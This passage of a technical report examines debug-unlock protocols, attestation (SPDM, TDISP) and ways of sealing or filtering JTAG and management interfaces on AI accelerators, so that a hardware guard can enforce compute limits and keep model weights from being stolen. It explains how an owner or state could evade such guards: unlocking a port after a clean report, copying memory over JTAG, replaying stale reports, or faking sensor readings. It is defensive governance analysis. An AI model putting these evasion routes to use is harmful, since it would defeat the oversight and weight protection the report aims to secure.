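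In production, each debug level has its own key hash. The lowest level opens the security block, and the company that builds the chip decides what the others do. The company could let one of these levels open the chip's main JTAG port or its scan chains. An accelerator that uses Caliptra's unlock exactly as published could therefore expose anything from very little to almost everything.

The specification is inconsistent about what happens to the chip's secrets. Its section on unlocking describes them as "irreversibly destroyed", but its section on fuses describes them as "temporarily zeroized" when the chip enters debug mode. The second description probably refers to the copies that the chip loads from its fuses into registers at start-up. Both descriptions could then be true of those copies, and the chip would load new ones at the next normal start. CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide supports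 this reading because it describes erasing the secrets in the fuses as part of the move to the scrap state, which is permanent.

If that reading is right, an unlocked chip temporarily loses the secrets its identity is based on and shouldn't be able to sign attestation reports under that identity. A restart restores the same identity, which is convenient for repairs. But any change that an engineer or attacker saved to the board's flash memory during the session could also survive the restart, unless a signature check caught it.

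The erasure also covers only Caliptra's own secrets. Caliptra signals to the rest of the chip that debugging has begun, but the accelerator's designers have to arrange for other sensitive data, such as weights, to be erased.

Like OpenTitan, Caliptra has a permanent repair state. Entering it takes a secret token and a signal on a separate pin. A chip in final production, which Caliptra calls PROD_END, can't enter the repair state, but it can still accept a signed debug unlock. To give up access, the maker would also have to leave the slots for unlock keys empty and permanently block anyone from filling them.

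### Adoption in accelerators

CHIPS Alliance released the final specification for Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post from that month, reported broad adoption since version 1.0 but named no accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. Around that time, SemiAnalysis wrote in *Caliptra* that it expected Microsoft and Google to require the design in all compute, networking and storage-controller chips for their data centres.

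A chip with Caliptra may not have this unlock. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) list manufacturing and production unlocking among the features of version 2.0, so chips based on earlier versions may use a different method. Work on version 2.2 was under way by August 2026, when CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced conference talks by engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The talks show that accelerator makers are involved in Caliptra, but they don't establish whether those companies' accelerators use the unlock.

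Working software exists for Arm's specification. Arm's *adac-rs* provides tools for creating and signing certificates and tokens, and the open-source project Trusted Firmware-M has built the protocol into its security firmware. But no public document appears to name an AI accelerator whose debug port can be unlocked with either Arm's or Caliptra's protocol.

### Who could use the keys to get around a guard

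A signing key is of little use to someone without access to the machine, because most unlocks need a connection to the chip, and Caliptra's also needs a signal on a pin. The accelerator's owner has that access but normally not the key, so a debug lock is at risk when the owner and a key holder work together or are the same party.

Some companies design the accelerators they use. Google, for example, designs its TPUs and presumably controls any unlock keys for them. A guard on such a chip would restrain the one company that could legitimately unlock the chip. A state that owns or directs a domestic chipmaker would be in the same position.

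A government could also order an independent maker to sign tokens. If it wanted to help a favoured company exceed an agreed limit on computation, the company's own staff could attach the debugger. If it wanted to steal a foreign company's weights, it would also need access to that company's machines, perhaps through a repair technician. Treaty partners worried about the limit and owners worried about theft therefore both have reason to object if one maker alone holds the key.

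A thief who copies a signing key can unlock every chip that trusts it. A thief who breaks into the signing server without copying the key must submit each request while the chip is waiting, because the challenge isn't known in advance, and must do so again whenever a chip locks. Makers can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs requests without releasing the key, and limit how many it signs. At 100 signatures a day, unlocking 10,000 accelerators once would take 100 days, though a single signature could be enough to steal a model.

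The theft could also happen in the factory. OpenTitan's provisioning plan entrusts secrets from outside the chip to one appliance on the factory floor, which is connected to a hardware security module. The plan also assumes that the company that makes the silicon won't collude with the one that packages and tests it. A government that distrusts another country's factories may not accept that assumption.

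### Giving up access after production

The surest way to prevent misuse of an unlock key is for the maker to lock the debug functions permanently before shipping the chip, so that no key can reopen them. There would then be no signing key to steal and no unlock token that the maker could be ordered to sign, although an attacker could still try to defeat the lock by inducing a fault in the chip.

The main drawback is that faults become harder to diagnose. Engineers could still use error logs and pass/fail self-tests, but these often reveal a fault without its cause. If one accelerator in a thousand starts giving wrong answers, an engineer who can't see inside it may take months longer to find out why, and the fault will keep disrupting the customer's training runs in the meantime. This objection is strong for a new chip but weaker for a mature one whose common faults the maker already understands.

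### Erasing keys and the guard pairing

A maker could keep the debug unlock but have the chip permanently erase its identity key and its pairing with the guard when unlocked. The guard would then no longer recognise the accelerator and would send it nothing. Returning the accelerator to service would require a new pairing, which several parties could supervise.

Caliptra erases its secrets once it detects the pin and the debug request, before it has checked any signature. That is safe if the secrets are restored after a restart, but if the erasure were permanent, anyone who could reach the pin and send a request could put the accelerator out of service. It would be better to block access to the secrets as soon as the request arrives and erase them only after validating a token.

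Erasing the pairing protects data that the guard hasn't yet released, but it doesn't stop the owner from using the unlocked accelerator without the guard. How useful that would be depends on the enclosure. If the PCIe and NVLink wires still end at the guard, the owner has to feed the accelerator through JTAG or another port that is too slow for most large training runs. If the owner can remove the accelerator and connect it to an ordinary board, the unlock may have given them an unguarded accelerator, and inspectors would have to notice that it was missing.

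Some Silicon Labs microcontrollers instead have a command that erases the main flash and working memory and then opens the debug port. This protects the previous user's data but, like the H100's reset, wouldn't stop an owner who has a backup of the model.

### Approval by several parties

Petrie and Aarne want several parties to sign the guard's firmware, and the same rule could apply to unlocking the accelerator. The maker, the owner, a regulator and a treaty partner might each hold a key, and the chip would unlock only if some minimum number of them signed.

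Suppose there are five key holders, each with a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief over the accelerator's life, and that the thefts are independent. If any one signature is enough, the chance that a thief can unlock the chip is about 23%. If three are needed, it falls to about 0.1%. Requiring all five would make unlocking with stolen keys almost impossible, but it would delay repairs. If each party has a 90% chance of answering a request on a given day, at least three will answer 99% of the time, but all five only 59% of the time. These figures leave out deliberate refusal, such as a rival government using a veto to keep another country's accelerators from being repaired.

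Engineers would also find this slow. They may restart a faulty chip dozens of times a day, and each loss of power requires a new token. The parties could reduce the delay by approving a one-week certificate for one chip and one laboratory. The laboratory could then sign its own tokens, but the parties would have to trust it for that week.

Caliptra's token already contains two signatures, so a maker could in principle give the two private keys to different organisations. However, the designers included both signatures in case one of the algorithms is broken. Anyone who broke one could forge the approval of the organisation whose key uses it.

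Whoever controls the code that counts the signatures could also change the rule. Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC implementation for RSE platform* explains that its developers put the authentication in updatable firmware instead of the first start-up code, partly because the start-up code can't change and any mistake in it would be permanent. If a guard did the same, a maker with sole control of firmware signing could issue an update that no longer requires the other parties' signatures. The parties would have to approve updates to that code as well, or put the check in unchangeable code and accept the risk of a flaw that nobody can fix.

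### A public log of unlocks

The parties could instead require every unlock to appear in a public log that allows new entries but no changes or deletions. A talk in CHIPS Alliance's 2026 conference programme proposes such a log for server firmware packages, but applying it to debug tokens would be a new use.

The chip would refuse a token without proof that it had been logged. The log repeatedly combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that one of a million entries is in the log, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, or 960 bytes at 48 bytes each, compared with the 7,500 bytes of Caliptra's existing token.

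A log makes it much harder to unlock an accelerator secretly, though it doesn't prevent the unlock. A government could still order a maker to sign an unlock, but treaty partners could see the entry and ask to inspect the accelerator. An unlock signed with a stolen key would be visible in the same way. Outside organisations would have to compare copies of the log, because the log's operator could otherwise show the chip one version and the public another.

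Makers would probably dislike publishing how often their products fail and which customers have problems. The log could replace each chip's identifier with a code that only the chip's owner and the inspectors can match to a machine, but the total number of unlocks would still be public.

### Destroying failed parts

Owners could also destroy failed accelerators in front of an inspector instead of sending them for repair. Caliptra's scrap state would help, because the inspector can still read the life-cycle state of a scrapped chip. But someone could fake the reading or present a different chip, so crushing the die is more convincing.

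The direct cost may be modest. If 2% of a cluster's accelerators fail in a year, destroying the failed ones costs at most 2% of the price of replacing the whole cluster's accelerators, and less if many were beyond repair anyway. The maker loses more, because it can't study the failures. Intermittent faults are also a problem for owners, who may have to destroy an accelerator that works almost all the time.

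The parties could let the maker examine a sample of the failed parts. Each chosen accelerator would enter a permanent repair state, lose its identity and pairing, and go to a supervised laboratory, which would destroy it after the tests. The maker could find most design errors this way without any unlocked accelerator returning to service. It would still lose the ability to debug faults that appear only in the customer's own machine, which would be the hardest access to replace.

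## Detecting an open interface and closing it

A guard can withhold data from an accelerator until it receives an attestation report showing that the accelerator's debug functions are closed. This check can miss an interface that opens after the report, so the guard's designers also need ways to close interfaces permanently or keep the owner from reaching them.

### Attestation before link keys

Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023) describes attestation as a comparison. A device supplies evidence about its state, the manufacturer publishes reference values, and a verifier compares the two under a policy that sets which differences are acceptable. If the guard were the verifier, the check could work like this:

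1. The guard requests the accelerator's certificates. It checks that they lead back to the manufacturer and identify the accelerator it is paired with.
2. It sends a fresh random number and asks for measurements of the accelerator's firmware and settings.
3. The accelerator signs the measurements together with the random number, so the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The guard checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values its policy allows.
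5. If everything matches, the guard enables the encryption keys for the accelerator's links.

In the flexHEG design, the guard controls an encryption engine that holds the link keys, so it can cut the accelerator off by not loading them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the H100 and its driver instead start by agreeing on a master secret and deriving 44 session keys from it. The user checks the attestation report after that and then switches the GPU to a ready state. A guard outside the key exchange could still withhold the data, even though it couldn't withhold the keys.

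Checking an H100's report also depends on NVIDIA. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It checks one NVIDIA online service for revoked certificates and gets the reference values from another. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA also supports offline checks. They suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list of the guards' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists. Treaty partners could do the same for accelerators.

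The report may also travel through equipment that the owner controls. According to NVIDIA, the BMC on the GB200 switch tray collects signed measurements from the security chips and passes them to the verifier. The BMC can't alter them without invalidating the signatures. But one of NVIDIA's commands lets the requester omit the random number, and the BMC then generates one. A guard should always supply its own number, because otherwise an owner who controlled the BMC could return a report recorded before someone opened a debug port.

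### Which fields to check

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list what the H100 measures for its attestation report. The table shows the fields that matter most for side interfaces.

| Field | What the guard should require | What the field could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Debug-related fuses | The values of a locked production chip | A fault that overrides the fuses |
| State of the debug interfaces | Closed | An unlock after the measurement |
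| Confidential mode | On, not off or DevTools | The mode selected for the next start |
| Firmware versions and signatures | Versions that the guard's governing parties have approved | An undiscovered flaw in an approved version |

Some of the H100's measurements can change after start-up, while others stay fixed for the session. The talk appears to treat the start-up state of the debug interfaces as one of the fixed measurements. If so, a report requested in the middle of a job might repeat the start-up value even if a debug interface had since opened.

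The measurements are also hard to interpret. The H100's report has 64 records, each containing a hash of a component or setting. A hash shows whether a setting matches an expected value, but not what the setting is. Guard designers would need to know which record covers the debug interfaces and which values mean "closed". For its ConnectX-9 network adapter, NVIDIA publishes a table that describes each measurement and marks the ones included in its reference file. A similar table for a GPU would give designers most of the information they need.

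The guard's policy matters as much as the data it checks. The strictest of Intel's example policies requires every measurement to match its reference value. A looser one checks only the permanent start-up code and the firmware, so that operators can change the configuration. An accelerator with genuine firmware and an open debug port could pass the looser policy.

A guard must also consider which part of the chip reports the debug state. Intel warns against trusting firmware to report its own measurement and prefers, where possible, a scheme called DICE, in which the device's certificates carry measurements of its firmware. But a debugger can change firmware in memory after start-up without changing the earlier measurement. A safer design would record any opening of the debug port in a hardware bit that firmware can read but not clear.

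### SPDM's record of debugging

SPDM, the protocol for requesting attestation from a device, has a standard way to report debug access. DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, version 1.4 (2025), defines a "device mode" measurement that contains plain values instead of a hash. One part gives the device's operating mode, such as manufacturing, normal operation, recovery or return for repair. Another has five yes-or-no fields about debugging, which can be non-invasive (usually observing a chip while it runs) or invasive (able to halt the chip or change its contents).

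Each field has a matching bit that shows whether the device can report it. Without that bit, a chip that doesn't track debugging would look the same as one that nobody had debugged.

Suppose an engineer unlocks an accelerator, changes a value in its memory and disconnects the debugger without resetting the chip. The accelerator can report all five fields. The table shows what the guard receives and what it would receive after a reset.

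| Debugging field | Before the reset | After the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive debugging is active now | No | No |
| Invasive debugging is active now | No | No |
| Non-invasive debugging has been active since the last reset | No | No |
| Invasive debugging has been active since the last reset | Yes | No |
| Invasive debugging has been active at least once since manufacturing | Yes | Yes |

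Before the reset, confidential mode is on, the firmware is an approved version and no debugger is attached. The guard still withholds the keys, because the accelerator has had an invasive debug session since its last reset and the changed value may remain in memory.

A reset clears the memory, but the permanent record of invasive debugging remains. The guard's designers would have to decide whether that record should bar the accelerator forever. A permanent ban is safest, since the engineer might have copied an identity key or changed something in the board's flash memory. But it would retire every accelerator the maker had debugged after manufacturing. A more lenient rule could allow the accelerator back after inspectors examined it and supervised a new pairing with the guard.

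SPDM has no permanent record for non-invasive debugging. If the engineer had only copied data through a monitoring function, a reset would remove the evidence from this measurement. The fields also don't distinguish between debugging tools. OpenTitan's *SoC Debug Control (soc_dbg_ctrl)* separates the debug features that customers can use from scan access and memory dumps, which expose much more. A guard that received only SPDM's fields couldn't tell which of these two kinds of access someone had used.

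A chip can support SPDM without providing this measurement, which is optional. NVIDIA's switch tray uses version 1.1 of the protocol, so a designer would have to check whether its chips report these fields.

### An unlock after the report

Suppose an accelerator produces a clean report at 10:00 and the guard enables its keys. At 10:05 the owner unlocks the JTAG port. The report remains valid until the guard requests another at 11:00, so the owner has 55 minutes. If the port can reach the accelerator's memory, the owner can copy about 14 GB in that time, assuming the same 50 MHz clock and protocol overhead as in the earlier JTAG estimate.

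If the chip measured its debug state again, the 11:00 report would reveal the unlock. The owner could reset the accelerator at 10:59 to clear the fields that cover only the time since the last reset. But the reset would interrupt the link, so the guard would request a new report, and the permanent record would show that invasive debugging had taken place. Without that record, the guard would see only an ordinary restart.

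Requesting a report every minute would limit the owner to copying about 260 MB between checks. That would protect most of a large model, but copying a key takes only microseconds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one. Inspectors would then respond sooner, but still after the owner had the key.

Two SPDM features help a little. A signed response can indicate whether any measurements have changed, but only across the requests covered by that signature, so it doesn't compare the 10:00 report with the 11:00 one. A guard can also ask for measurements of changes that haven't taken effect yet. If an accelerator supported this for its confidential mode, the guard could learn that the owner had selected "off" for the next start.

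### What TDISP requires when debugging is on

A faster response has to come from the accelerator. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), part of the PCIe standard, sets out how a protected virtual machine can come to trust a device. Security software on the host locks the device's configuration, checks its attestation report and lets it run. If a setting that affects security changes after the lock, the device must enter an error state.

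According to Intel's guide for device makers (Intel, 2023), TDISP allows debug features, but they must not compromise the confidentiality or integrity of the virtual machine's data. Intel adds that a device should report to the host when debug mode is on or a debugger is attached, and names SPDM's device-mode fields as one way to do this.

The PCIe standard for link encryption goes further and recommends, in a note on good practice, that the link become insecure if a change in debug settings could expose protected data. TDISP then requires the device interface to enter its error state. In the example above, the accelerator's link would fail at 10:05, when the owner unlocked the port, so the guard would not have to wait until 11:00 to find out.

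This would be a much better defence than periodic reports, but a guard couldn't rely on TDISP alone. The link failure is recommended but not required. The device erases confidential data when the host tells it to stop the interface, so a debug port might open before the erasure unless the chip's designers ensure the erasure happens first. TDISP also covers PCIe but not NVLink, and it protects only the data of a protected virtual machine, so an owner could avoid its rules by running jobs outside one.

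Under TDISP, the host can also forbid firmware updates when it locks a device, and the ban lasts as long as the lock. A guard could use this to prevent a signed update over SMBus between attestation and the start of a job, provided that the device enforces the ban on every interface.

TDISP is also not available everywhere. The H100 system in the *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* experiments did not support NVIDIA's trusted I/O feature and used bounce buffers instead.

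### Scanning the H100's registers

Outsiders can test whether some of the chip's protections work as the manufacturer describes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports such a test of the firewall that confidential mode places between the host and the H100's control registers. The researchers wrote a program that read the GPU's 16 MB register space over PCIe in 4,194,304 four-byte reads, and ran it with confidential mode off and then on.

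| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With the mode off, about 333,000 locations returned values. The firewall reduced that number by 99.7%, which is good evidence that it does most of what NVIDIA describes. An owner who turns the mode off can read the blocked locations again.

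The researchers could not determine what many of the remaining 1,042 locations do, because NVIDIA doesn't publish a description of the registers and its open-source software refers to only a few. They called on NVIDIA to explain these registers and why the host needs them. Some probably support basic management, such as resetting the GPU. Together the 1,042 locations hold only about 4 KB, but the host can read them repeatedly, and a value that changed during a job could reveal something about that job.

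A zero in the scan can mean that a location is blocked, is unused or contains zero. The program only read the registers, so it didn't test whether the host could still write to a location that returned zero. The result comes from one GPU model with one firmware version.

A guard on the PCIe link could block access to the 1,042 locations, so the same kind of survey would be more informative on side interfaces, where the guard can't intervene. Researchers could record which JTAG instructions, SMBus commands and memory test functions respond in each mode and in the first moments after power-up. If a JTAG debug function worked with confidential mode off and stopped with it on, that would support NVIDIA's claim about the mode, but also show that the owner can reopen the port by turning the mode off. If the function never worked on a production chip, guard designers could worry much less about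 the mode.

At the JTAG rate used earlier, 4,194,304 reads would take only about four seconds. The hard part is knowing which instructions to try and what the responses mean. An undocumented instruction could also change the chip's state or damage it. The command lists from Graphcore and NVIDIA are a useful starting point, but only a test can show whether a chip also accepts unlisted commands. No independent test of the H100's JTAG port appears to be public.

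### Four ways to close an interface

Designers can close an interface inside the chip, on the board, around the board or at the point where commands enter. The table compares how each method affects its interface when the attacker owns the machine.

| Method | Stops code loading? | Stops data readout? | Stops changes to protections? | Cost to operators | Suits existing boards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
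| Disable the port in silicon | Only if the lock also covers programming | Yes, unless a fault defeats the lock | Yes, unless a fault defeats the lock | Engineers can't examine the chip's internals after a failure | Only if the chip already has a suitable lock |
| Leave the pins unconnected | No, because the owner can attach wires | No | No | Engineers lose board tests, or operators lose telemetry | Partly |
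| Seal the pins in the enclosure | Yes, until someone breaks in | Yes, until someone breaks in | Yes, until someone breaks in | Repairs require opening the enclosure | Yes, after an inspection |
| Filter management commands | Yes, if it blocks updates | Yes, if it blocks memory dumps | Yes, if it blocks the relevant settings | Operators lose debug dumps and some remote controls | Yes, if the filter covers every route |

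**Disabling the port in silicon.** A permanent lock protects the port even if someone opens the enclosure. Some manufacturers already offer one on chips other than AI accelerators. Texas Instruments' *Debug Security* states that the JTAG port on its most secure processors is locked by default and that customers can disable it permanently with a fuse.

A debug lock may cover less than its name suggests. Microchip's *Configuring Debug Lock* describes a microcontroller with a fuse that blocks all debugging but still allows programming. The fuse helps prevent someone from reading data or changing settings through a debugger, but they can still load code. A guard designer should check which functions a lock blocks, and whether it covers scan and memory tests.

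The main cost is again that faults become harder to diagnose, but operators would still get temperature and power readings over SMBus.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guard hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. A debug lock that needed a new circuit would face similar delays. If current chips already have an unused debug fuse, the manufacturer could program it on newly made chips much sooner, and perhaps on installed ones too.

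A board designer can leave JTAG pins without a connector and tie them to a fixed safe voltage. This costs almost nothing and stops a technician from casually plugging in a debugger. It doesn't stop an owner with a soldering iron, so it doesn't settle any of the three questions on its own.

Closing an interface can disable a useful function. Tenstorrent's Blackhole board uses the accelerator's JTAG port to enforce a power limit, so cutting that connection would remove a safety feature. Disconnecting SMBus would leave operators without out-of-band temperature readings and fault reports.

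A package designer could make an interface much harder to reach by leaving its contacts unconnected inside the chip package. For example, if the designer didn't bring out the direct access contacts of the HBM stacks, an owner would have to open the package to reach them, which could destroy the accelerator. The memory's manufacturer would lose a way to test the stacks after assembly, and the change wouldn't protect existing packages.

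Sealing a board in an enclosure keeps the owner away from every pin inside, including undocumented ones. This suits existing boards because it doesn't require changes to the accelerator, but someone has to inspect each board before sealing it, since the owner could have already attached a device to the JTAG port. The enclosure also has to let out the accelerator's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts in modern models.

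Petrie and Aarne point out that a larger enclosure is easier to deploy but more likely to contain a part that needs repair. If each accelerator has a 2% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight accelerators has an 85% chance of going the year without a failure, while one with 72 has a 23% chance. If the operator could manage with 68 of the 72, the chance of not having to open the enclosure that year would rise to about 98.5%.

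Spare accelerators work best when all the accelerators connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's NVL72. In a grid like the one Google uses for its TPUs, a failed chip also disrupts the routes between its neighbours. Spares don't help with failures of the shared power supply or cooling, which can still force someone to open the enclosure.

### Filtering management commands

Sealing the pins doesn't protect an accelerator from commands that arrive over a management bus. The guard could receive these commands first and pass on only the ones on a permitted list. It would block everything else, including vendor commands it didn't recognise.

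The list might let operators read temperatures, power, fault counts and firmware versions, and lower the power limit within a safe range. It would block memory dumps, debug tokens, changes to confidential mode and direct commands to the voltage regulator. The guard could handle firmware updates separately, checking that each update had the required approvals before delivering it.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra SPDM VDM Commands* lists commands for the Caliptra security block. A guard could safely allow some of them, such as those that read the firmware version and the device's identity. Others read the debug log, clear it or clear the attestation log. The debug log's contents could be sensitive, and clearing either log could destroy evidence. Caliptra requires authorisation to clear the attestation log, so a guard needs more options than allowing or blocking each command.

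SPDM lets a management controller and a device set up an encrypted session, and a guard between them couldn't read the commands inside it. The guard would have to block such sessions or be one of the session's two endpoints. Long messages may also arrive in pieces, so the guard should assemble the whole command before deciding whether to allow it.

A permitted command could still contain malformed data that triggers a bug in the accelerator's firmware. The guard can reduce this risk by writing a new command from the values it has checked instead of forwarding the original. Someone would also have to review the list of permitted commands after each firmware update.

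The filter works only if the owner can't get around it, so the bus between the guard and the accelerator has to be inside the enclosure, together with any baseboard controller on that bus. The guard must also check commands that arrive over PCIe, because the host can change the H100's confidential mode that way without using SMBus.

### The server's control module as the guard

The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which Petrie and Aarne propose as a location for the whole guard, could do this filtering. It is a standard plug-in card that holds a server's management and security functions, and an operator can replace it without changing the motherboard. The module in NVIDIA's NVL72 is slightly smaller than the standard one but has the same electrical connections.

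The module is an attractive place to put a guard in existing machines. It already receives power readings and other information about the board, and replacing it is less likely to slow the accelerators than replacing a network card. It also normally handles the operator's management commands, so a guard there could check them before they reach the accelerator.

The stated weakness of a module off the main data path is that it is easier to deceive with false readings. A module that received only power and temperature readings, for example, would have to infer the computation from them, and an owner could falsify them by altering the sensors. This is a serious problem for counting training computation but matters less for filtering, because the module can block a forbidden command without knowing what the accelerator is computing.

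Petrie and Aarne say that the module might be able to read the accelerator's HBM directly over PCIe, which would give it better evidence, but they note that NVIDIA's confidential computing blocks other devices from doing this. A guard in the control module would rely on confidential mode to keep the JTAG port closed, but the same mode would stop it from reading the memory it needs to check. NVIDIA would have to make an exception for the guard, and that exception would be another way into the accelerator's memory.
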